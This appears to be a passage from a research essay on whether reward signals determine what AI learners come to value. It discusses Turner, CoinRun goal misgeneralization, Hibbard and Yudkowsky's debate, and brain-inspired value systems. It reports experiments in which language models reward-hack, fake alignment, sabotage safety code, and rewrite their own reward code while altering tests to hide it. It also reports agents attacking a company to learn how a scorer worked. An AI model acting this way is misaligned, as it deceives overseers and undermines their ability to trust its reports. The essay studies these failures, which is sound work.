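Turner added a note in 2023 that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These adjust how likely a network is to take each action without requiring it to predict the action's results. Critics on LessWrong object that many learners fall outside this class. A program that contains a reward function and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, because its designers built it that way. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, but he doesn't think real systems trained by reinforcement learning become more like it as they improve.

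Turner himself raises a different difficulty, about training on many tasks. If a model makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 kinds of task, thinking about mazes can help in ten attempts, but thinking about what earns a high score could help in all 10,000. Reward-focused thinking might therefore grow stronger than anything specific to a task. Turner answers that training equally favors any other motive that leads the model to do the tasks. That is true, but there may be fewer such motives when there are so many unrelated tasks.

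The argument is weaker still for language models. The trash robot had to discover the button, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. So the thoughts Turner expected to be missing may already be present, and reinforcement learning could strengthen them. He noted in 2022 that he had not analyzed this case. He has since said he finds direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did then, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

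These replies don't refute Turner's logical point, but they make his prediction less certain for present systems. Only experiments can show which motives such systems acquire.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) reports an early experimental test using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to reach a coin without touching enemies or obstacles. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and could not get reward any other way. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The trained agents could still navigate the levels, but they often missed the coin and went to the end.

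This is goal misgeneralization, in which a learner in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The agents had learned the game well enough to get past the pits, but they used that skill to reach the wrong place.

In a related test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it tended to go to the gem. Langosco and colleagues remark that this is a mistake only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. The rewards had not distinguished yellow objects from lines, so they gave the agent no information about which the designers intended.

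In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues got the same result in CoinRun, but they also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect it wherever it appeared. Langosco and colleagues likewise found that the failure became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels.

Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in 2 of every 100 levels, and an agent that runs to the end misses both. It earns an average reward of 9.8 per level, while an agent that goes for the coin earns 10. The difference is small, but the two agents no longer earn the same reward, so training can favor the one that goes for the coin.

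This is good evidence for the view that a well-chosen signal can be trusted, given enough experience. The agents didn't have to see the coin in every possible position, and the reward for the coin stayed the same. But the researchers had to vary the right thing, and they knew that agents might confuse the coin with the end of the level because they had built the levels themselves. Someone training a machine for the outside world would have to guess which of thousands of coincidences matter.

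*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps did 3.63% better than its baseline when the coin was moved, but this could mean only that it had learned not to get stuck or killed. A different algorithm, ACE, kept learning in the altered levels without any reward information, and the paper reports that it generalized to the correct goal. If so, designers can overcome the problem, but the reward alone can't have done it, because the rewards up to that point fitted both goals. The difference must have come from how the algorithm used the altered levels.

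These agents were small, and their games were far simpler than the work AI systems do now. A modern language model contains the information that players usually want the coin, which might help it infer the right goal. It also contains information about many other goals that a designer would want to rule out.

### When a model learns to cheat

The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers wanted. Rewards for real work usually have gaps that a model can exploit, which is called reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to do this.

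Researchers started with a pretrained language model and taught it about ways to cheat on programming tests, using either specially written documents or instructions. One trick is to make a program quit with a success code before any test can fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones that allowed such tricks.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When they asked it about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it attempted sabotage in 12% of cases. The usual safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks on its own.

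The researchers then added a line to the training instructions saying that this cheating was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

A plausible explanation is that cheating meant something different in each case, even though the same code can earn the same reward in both. Rewarding a model for taking a forbidden shortcut strengthens whatever tendencies led it to break the rule, which may include a general willingness to deceive people. If the instructions permit the shortcut, taking it is a form of obedience.

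This result is the section's most direct evidence on whether reward settles what a learner comes to value. In CoinRun, the researchers changed which behavior earned reward by changing the levels. Here the rewarded behavior stayed almost the same, but describing it differently greatly changed how the model behaved elsewhere. The reward signal therefore can't be the only thing that determines what the model values.

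*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes something like the reverse. Researchers encouraged a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the remaining honest answers without the encouragement. The model still became more likely to cheat, apparently because the correct answers carried traces of the thinking behind them.

The Anthropic experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work. Outsiders can't easily repeat the full experiment because it used Anthropic's own tasks. An earlier study, *School of Reward Hacks*, found that teaching models to cheat on harmless tasks also led to wider misbehavior, which makes the basic effect more believable.

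It is less certain that the new description works. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehavior behind triggers in the context. A model might behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave again when a prompt resembles its training. Riché and nielsrolf raised a related objection to inoculation prompting in February 2026. If researchers train a model with a certain line in its instructions and test it without that line, the model may behave well only because it has tied its bad behavior to the line. The reframing would still have changed what generalized, but it might have restricted the bad aims to certain conditions without removing them.

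*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how such behavior can spread. A model starts with a shortcut for one task, may then learn to pursue whatever the evaluator can be made to reward on other tasks, and may eventually adapt its behavior to the evaluator itself. The survey claims only that this happens in some cases. It also describes how models and evaluators change in response to each other during training, which is a more complex version of the semantic drift in Rohde and Di Paolo's robot.

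According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the company Hugging Face seemed to have done so mainly to understand how a test's scorer worked.

An agent can be interested in how it is scored without wanting reward for its own sake. A student who finds out how an exam is marked may want the grade, a job that requires it, or just to finish early. Turner's definition would require a case where the agent could get the reward without doing the task, or do the task without getting the reward, and most reports of cheating don't include one.

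### Training that worked

None of this shows that training usually instills the wrong aims. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI systems could find ways to train misbehavior out of language models. The systems worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, an automated researcher proposed training data and methods, aiming to improve the model's scores on several safety tests at once without making it much less capable.

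Anthropic reports that the automated researcher, its model Claude, found fixes for all ten. The best methods also worked on safety tests that the researchers had withheld, and on Petri, a tool that puts models through long adversarial conversations. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop the methods.

On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, and human researchers closed 20%. For a model that started at 60, the automated method would have raised the score to 94 and the human one to 68. The automated researchers achieved this by testing repeatedly, so their lead may be due as much to persistence as to better ideas.

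The withheld tests matter most here because a model that had only memorized how to pass the original tests should have done badly on them, just as the CoinRun agents did badly when the coin moved. These models did well, so the training had taught them something broader than the answers it rewarded or demonstrated. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had earlier reported that an automated agent could reduce flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak through further training, and that it did better than methods that didn't adapt to the results.

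Neither study shows that reward alone can settle a model's values. The automated researchers could change the training data and method as well as any reward, and they kept the combinations that improved behavior on several tests. They were in effect searching for training that generalized well. This is a sensible response to underdetermination, and its success suggests that the problem is often manageable when people can measure what they want.

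Some important qualities are much harder to measure than flattery. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated researchers will produce undetected systematic errors, because optimization leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Automated researchers' mistakes may also differ from human ones, and several AI systems may make the same mistake because they share training data. The withheld tests protect against some of these errors, but only if the tests don't all miss the same problem. For example, a model that had learned to behave well whenever a conversation looked like a safety test could pass all of them.

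### An experiment that could decide it

A good experiment would give differently built learners the same rewards and test whether they come to value the same things. Darwin VII would be a convenient subject because its engineers can change the wiring and record every connection.

The engineers could train seven robots as before, with stripes, high tones and good taste always together. After training, they would stop all changes to the connections so the robots couldn't learn from the tests, then present striped blocks with low tones and blobbed blocks with high tones. Suppose all seven followed the stripes. If each robot had been equally likely to follow either cue, all seven would agree by chance only once in 64 times, so something in the design must have favored stripes. The engineers would then train another group with weaker connections from sight and stronger ones from sound, without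 changing the tastes or the value area. If the new robots followed the tones, the wiring had determined which cue they followed.

A defender of well-chosen signals could fairly reply that the robots had too little experience. To test this, the engineers should add a few mixed blocks to training, with taste following the stripes, and then try the robots on blocks that separate the cues in new ways, such as stripes in poor light or with a new tone. They should measure how often robots with different wiring agree on these new blocks as training becomes more varied. If agreement rises toward 100%, the signal and the experience together settle what the robots pursue, whatever their wiring. If it levels off well below that, more training of the same sort won't settle what they pursue.

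Language models would need a larger version of this experiment. Several models with different earlier training would receive the same tasks and rewards, but with different descriptions of what the rewarded behavior meant. People who had not designed the training would choose the tests. Some tests would let a model earn reward without completing the task, or complete the task without earning reward. Others would resemble the training closely enough to set off a hidden trigger. The researchers would also have to make sure the models couldn't easily tell a test from real use. Finally, they would have to look inside the models for differences, because two motives can produce the same behavior on every test anyone thinks of.

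The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate which "motives" lay behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Such an investigation can suggest a cause, but to confirm it, a company would have to retrain the model with the suspected cause removed and see whether the motive still appeared.

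## Can an inborn signal be built to produce values people accept?

Even if a training method reliably gave machines whatever values it rewarded, somebody would still have to decide what to reward. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to give machines far more intelligent than people a value that people could live with, and he chose human happiness. Anyone who makes such a proposal has to explain who picks the standard and why the signal will still measure it after the machine has learned a great deal.

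### Happiness as an innate value

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, argues against controlling intelligent machines with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He points out that learning needs values, which he also calls emotions, to reinforce some behaviors and discourage others. In animals these values include eating and avoiding pain, but he would give machines different ones.

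Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the recognizer into a more powerful machine as its innate values. Human happiness would reinforce what the machine had been doing, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values. In reinforcement learning terms, the recognizer supplies a reward, and the predictions work like a value function.

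Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002) adds that such a machine would learn new emotions from its innate ones, as students do. This is close to acquired value. He expects the machine to develop some interests of its own this way, such as wanting more accurate simulations because they help it make people happy. He thinks these interests will be safe because they derive from human interests and so remain subordinate to them. But as with the light in the toy value system, an acquired value stays subordinate only if the learning rule keeps checking it against the innate one.

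Hibbard himself saw another danger, that a machine maximizing average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose three people rate their lives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the third person dies, the average rises to 0.85. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard suggested continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the average falls to 0.57 instead of rising. He also wanted the machine to weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and long-term happiness more heavily than immediate pleasure.

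### The tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky criticized the proposal in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's recognizer would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, an example he had already used in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He also told a story about a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize clouds.

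In a mailing-list post, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognizers would be more accurate than people and would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. He also complained that Yudkowsky was criticizing an idea that Hibbard had since revised.

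Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the tank story illustrated a general problem with learning from labeled examples. While the machine is young, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody can teach it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles will outweigh a few frowning programmers. He also rejected the idea that a superintelligence would see the mistake and correct it, since the recognizer defines what the machine counts as a mistake.

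His essay *Magical Categories* puts numbers on the problem. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images. Each way of sorting those images into smiles and non-smiles is a possible category, which makes

$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

categories in all. No realistic set of examples could rule out all but one. This is the argument about Darwin VII's mixed blocks on a much larger scale, and it doesn't depend on the tank story, which Yudkowsky says he never managed to trace to an original source.

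Later in the exchange, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had shown only particular systems failing in trivial ways. He had a point, because we can't tell from the number of possible categories how often a good learner will settle on a bad one. Present-day AI systems easily distinguish a happy person from a drawing of a smiley face. But Hibbard's machine would also search for whatever its recognizer scores highly, which would test the recognizer much harder than sorting ordinary photographs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that they could make accurate image classifiers fail by searching for tiny changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice.

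In his essay, Yudkowsky also raises an objection that applies even if the machine recognizes exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could fix their faces in a permanent smile. In his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard says that Yudkowsky confuses reinforcement learning with one algorithm, when it is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means. That answers the complaint about neural networks but not the objection about permanent smiles, which concerns the machine's motive.

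### A recognizer that keeps learning

The revision Hibbard had in mind was his 2004 design, which has two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognize people and their happiness, and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognizes. The second learns how to act, and is reinforced by human happiness as the first recognizes it. Hibbard thought this would be safer in a changing world than a fixed recognizer.

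Hibbard's design does address the weakness of Rohde and Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, whose estimator stayed fixed while the robot's behavior changed. If Hibbard's recognizer began to mistake nervous laughter for happiness, people could disagree and it could learn from that.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the first proposal. In *Magical Categories* he predicts that a machine built this way would mass-produce something it couldn't distinguish from programmers agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happy. His example assumes the machine already has enormous power, but people's corrections could be very useful before then. A more ordinary weakness is that the recognizer helps determine who can correct it. If it stops recognizing 10 people out of 100, only the other 90 can tell it about the mistake.

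### Changing people to make them easier to please

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admits to a different error. His machine would maximize its reinforcement "by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He credits the general point to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, who had analyzed reinforcement learners mathematically. He still denies that his machine would make tiny smiling faces. The error is close to Yudkowsky's example of the permanent smile, except that the modified people would really be satisfied.

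Hibbard's replacement, described in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), has two stages. The first agent learns a model of the world, including each person's values, but takes no action except to report the model. Separate AI agents of about human ability talk to people for it and give it evidence. The second agent uses the finished model to choose actions.

To evaluate a possible future, the second agent simulates each person as they were when the agent started, shows each simulation that future, and asks for a rating from 0 to 1. Suppose Ana wants to finish a novel, and the agent can either help her or alter her brain so that she is happy staring at a wall. The ratings below are invented.

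| What the machine does | Rating by Ana as she would be afterward | Rating by Ana as she is now |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her finish the novel | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alters her to enjoy staring at a wall | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A machine that used the first column of ratings would alter Ana. Hibbard's agent uses the second, so it helps her with the novel. In simplified notation, it calculates the utility of a future *x* as

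$$u(x) = \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{d \in D_0} f\big(u_{d,0}(x)\big)$$

*D*<sub>0</sub> is the list of people alive when the agent starts, and *u*<sub>*d*,0</sub>(*x*) is the rating that person *d* would have given at that time. Because the list is fixed, the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. The function *f* rises more slowly at higher ratings, which favors people who are badly off. If *f* is the square root and two people give ratings of 0.81 and 0.16, the utility is 0.65. Adding 0.09 to the higher rating raises the utility to about 0.67, while adding 0.09 to the lower one raises the utility to 0.70.

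Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its best model and do nothing else, essentially because it makes no predictions about how people will use the report. He has no such proof for the second agent, but he argues that it won't cause human extinction because every sane person would rate extinction close to 0. His argument seems right for disasters that a simulated person would notice. But the simulated Ana visits a future only briefly, and Hibbard concedes that she visualizes it without living in it, so she might approve of a world whose drawbacks take years to appear. Nobody has tested the design, because it is far too demanding for any real computer to run.

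People's values change, so Hibbard suggests that the agent periodically measure them again, though he warns that this has risks too. His agent plans as if its current utility function will last forever, so it has no reason to prevent the update. A machine that could foresee the update might try to prevent it, like Yudkowsky's machine protecting its third supergoal. Each new measurement would also include any changes the machine had already caused in people.

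Hibbard develops the approach further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Hibbard (2019) compares his design with Russell's *Human Compatible* and welcomes the book as a vindication, since both want a machine that starts out ignorant of human preferences and learns them by interacting with people. He calls his function *f* "a hack", but sees no good theoretical way to combine different people's ratings.

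### Who would choose the values

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about politics as well as design. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) criticized the guidelines of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Hibbard expected corporations to build machines that valued profit, and governments to build machines that valued political and military power, whatever individual researchers wanted. He thought only a public movement and enforceable regulation could make them protect everyone's interests. He also objected that the guidelines let programmers define words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organization could define them to suit itself.

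In his reply, Yudkowsky (2003) agreed that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete but thought Hibbard was worried about the wrong thing. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a set that fairly represented humanity, and he believed that anyone who truly understood how would want to. He thought the danger was that people with powerful computers and little understanding would build something that didn't do what they expected. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also doubted that officials could tell from inspecting a design whether its morality was safe.

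Companies now choose the values they want in their models, as Hibbard expected, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents describe much more than profit. Yudkowsky's separate concern about mistakes has also held up, since a company still can't be sure that its training will produce the values it chose.

Hibbard's own proposal left important choices open. "Happiness" needs a definition as much as "good" does, and the people who label the first smiling faces would influence that definition. In 2004 he said that a political process should settle the details of the reward. He also wanted well-adjusted teachers for young AIs, and in a passage quoted in another reply, by Durant Schoon (2003), he proposes screening the teachers like people who control major weapons.

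### When a learner can reach its own signal

Reward tampering occurs when a learner interferes with whatever produces its reward. It is only one form of reward hacking, since a model can pass a programming test by a trick without changing the scoring system. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering, changing the reward function and feeding it false information.

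Suppose a block-gripping robot gets a reward of 1 for every cube with high conductance and finds one every five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted future reward is about 1.6. If it could instead hold a piece of wire against its taste sensor and get a reward of 1 at every step, the total would be 10. A robot that plans for the most reward should therefore use the wire if it knows about it.

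One remedy is to have the robot judge plans by their effects in the world. If it counts the striped cubes in its model of the world, putting a wire on the sensor doesn't raise the count. Hibbard's 2012 agent works roughly this way, and he argues that it has a reason to keep observing its surroundings accurately. But the remedy doesn't stop the robot from altering Ana so that she is satisfied, because its model will then correctly show that she is. When a reward comes from people, manipulating them is another way of tampering with it.

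A learner could also do the opposite and remove its reward system. In a 2002 exchange quoted in Hibbard's *Re: FAI and SSSM*, Yudkowsky says that a goal system run by reinforcement would "short out" once it could modify itself. The machine would judge every change by its current goals, and it would delete the reinforcement system because further reinforcement could only alter those goals. Hibbard replies that Yudkowsky is assuming a crude learner. He says a good one needs a model of the world to connect its actions with distant rewards, and that reasoning and planning would emerge from that model.

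So a machine whose goal is reward has a reason to take over the signal, while a machine with other goals may have a reason to delete it. Turner's trash-collecting robot is a milder case of a machine with other goals, since it leaves the reward button alone. Hibbard's answer was a better world model, but that would help either kind of machine carry out its plan.

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm suggest in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that reward maximizers may never become superintelligent, because they don't model themselves and so can't protect or improve their own hardware. That would limit the damage they could do, but the argument depends on a learner that doesn't model itself, and current language models can describe in detail how researchers train and run them.

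Language models have tampered with their rewards in experiments. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, at first by flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered tests, which hid the change. A model that hadn't been trained on the earlier tasks never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The researchers had made tampering easy, but they had never trained the model to do it.

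Tampering can look like acquired value, because in both cases the machine's history changes what triggers its signal. In Darwin V, the designers wanted this to happen. The robot didn't choose to change its value system, and the change was useful only because the sight of blobs predicted a bad taste. In the wire example, the robot acts in order to change the signal, which then stops carrying information about cubes.

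The robot that pushed its red objects into clusters is harder to classify. Its actions changed the timing of its rewards, but it did not plan this. Designers who look only for deliberate tampering would miss a case like this.

### Starting from mammalian instincts

Hibbard proposed a new innate value, while Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay examine the values people already have in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016). They use "value system" to mean the goals that guide an agent, which is closer to its meaning in alignment, although they draw on neuroscience. They suggest that human values come from instincts shared with other mammals, human thinking, and thousands of years of culture.

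They base the instincts on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. By stimulating and damaging parts of animals' brains, he identified seven emotional systems that he thought all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and separation distress. A machine that learned human values from behavior might learn faster if it started with these systems. For example, it could see signs of care and separation distress in a parent holding a crying child before it knew anything about families.

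The article proposes a direction for research but doesn't test a machine. Its foundations are also disputed. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in *Of Mice and Men* (2007) that circuits for behaviors such as freezing or attacking needn't correspond to emotions such as fear or anger. Even if Panksepp is right, designers would presumably want a machine to understand rage without having any. Someone would therefore have to choose among the instincts, and couldn't do so from Sarma and Hay's description alone.

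Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wants to know how inborn circuits produce concern for other people. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, begun in 2022 and since revised, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn circuits that supply rewards and drives. Edelman's value systems, such as the locus coeruleus, are in much the same part of the brain as the steering subsystem.

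Inborn circuits don't contain learned concepts like "my friend lost her job", so it is puzzling how they could respond to one. Byrnes's answer goes roughly like this:

1. An inborn circuit responds to a crude sign that another person is present, such as a face or voice.
2. The learning subsystem learns to predict that response, so that merely thinking about a friend can set it off.
3. Other learned predictors link situations to the person's own feelings. Thinking about the friend's bad news then produces a faint echo of distress.
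4. The steering subsystem receives both signals together and treats the distress as somebody else's. It can then make the thought unpleasant, which motivates the person to help.

This depends on learned connections into an inborn system, as does the 1994 model by Friston and colleagues. In posts from late 2025, Byrnes separates a reward for other people's well-being from a reward for their approval, and argues that the approval reward explains much of people's pride and willingness to follow norms.

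Byrnes supports the account with findings about animal and human brains, but no one has built a machine that acquires compassion this way. Turner raised the main difficulty in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), where he argues that genes can't directly specify a circuit for a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Byrnes's four steps are meant to get around this, but each prediction could attach to the wrong thing. A machine might learn to respond to cartoon characters, or to avoid thinking about people who suffer.

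He also acknowledges that copying human social instincts wouldn't guarantee good behavior, because people have them and are still sometimes cruel. The instincts also include envy and spite. Designers could leave those out, but the resulting mixture would be untested. Byrnes has criticized simpler proposals too. In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton suggested in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems could learn from measurements such as a user's heart rate and sleep, and that feedback from people could adjust the reward. Byrnes replied that a capable enough learner would have reason to manipulate the people giving the feedback.

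### Social reward and purpose in robots

In *From social interaction to ethical AI* (2018), the developmental roboticists Rolf, Crook and Steil want robots to become socially acceptable by developing among people. They propose rewards that come from social interaction, together with learning systems that go beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. They use the idea of "needs" to connect rewards with goals.

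A robot with a need for company might ask a person to play, and the person could understand the request without knowing about the robot's rewards. The need would also last longer than a single smile or frown. The roadmap by Rolf and colleagues poses questions for future experiments, so it can't yet show that such needs lead to ethical behavior. Hibbard's admission applies here too, because a robot that needs company could learn to make people dependent on it. The people around the robot would also set much of the standard for its behavior, so a robot raised among bullies might learn to please them.

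Robots like the AIBO on the play mat choose their own goals out of curiosity. Such a robot may learn a great deal that is useless to its owner, or do something the owner doesn't want. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, by Gianluca Baldassarre and colleagues, examines how people can guide the robot without giving up the benefits of its autonomy.

One proposed answer is to give a robot a "purpose", which specifies what people want it to learn, do or avoid in any setting. Engineers can hard-wire the purpose or let the robot learn it from people. The robot then has to turn the purpose into goals for its current setting and learn the skills to reach them. With the purpose "keep the floor safe to walk on", a robot in a kitchen might practice wiping up spills, and one in a nursery might practice picking up toys. If the nursery robot also had the purpose of not disturbing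 anyone, it would have to decide what to do about toys beside a sleeping child.

Baldassarre and colleagues explain their framework with hypothetical examples and don't report a robot that stayed aligned over a lifetime of learning. Breaking the problem into steps should make failures easier to find, since engineers could check separately whether the robot had misunderstood the purpose, chosen the wrong goal for the room, or lacked the skill. But the framework serves the purposes of designers and users, and Gabriel's distinction between what people want and what is right applies to those purposes too; for example, a landlord's purpose for a robot may not suit the tenant.

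### How far the two fields read each other

Hibbard's proposal for innate emotions and human teachers appeared at almost the same time as Huang and Weng's robot with innate values and a human trainer. His four technical texts from 2001 to 2012 discussed above don't mention Edelman, Sporns or Weng. The last of them, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, has 27 references, including works by Yudkowsky, by Muehlhauser and Helm, and by other writers on AI risk.

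Hibbard read some neuroscience. His 2002 and 2004 papers both cite a model of how the brain responds to unexpected rewards. The 2004 paper also cites an experiment on temporal-difference learning in people that Friston co-wrote, but it doesn't cite Friston's 1994 work on value systems.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* and his 2003 and 2006 replies to Hibbard don't name the three roboticists either. These are short texts written for an argument, so the omission means little by itself. A citation would be more likely in longer works such as Hibbard's 2002 book, also called *Super-Intelligent Machines*, which has a chapter on neuroscience, or *Creating Friendly AI*, which discusses pain and pleasure as products of evolution. The shorter texts can't show whether either of these works cites Edelman.

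The opening sections of the robotics surveys show a similar pattern. In theirs, Lungarella and colleagues cite Edelman, Sporns and Weng but mention ethics only once, to point out that experiments on robots raise "no ethical issues". When their survey came out in 2003, there was little writing on Friendly AI to cite. Yang's much later survey includes ethics among the relationships that are hard for simple robots to build, and considers how to combine human needs with the utilities of robots. Its opening sections don't mention value alignment, though that is close to the problem they describe.

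The two fields were not completely separate. Rolf and colleagues put ethical AI in the title of a paper for a conference on development, and Baldassarre and colleagues used the word "alignment" in the title of theirs. Sarma and Hay went in the other direction, drawing on the neuroscience of emotion. In his 2019 comparison with Russell, Hibbard says a weakness of his 2012 paper was that it did not cite research on inverse reinforcement learning, which was much closer to his own work.
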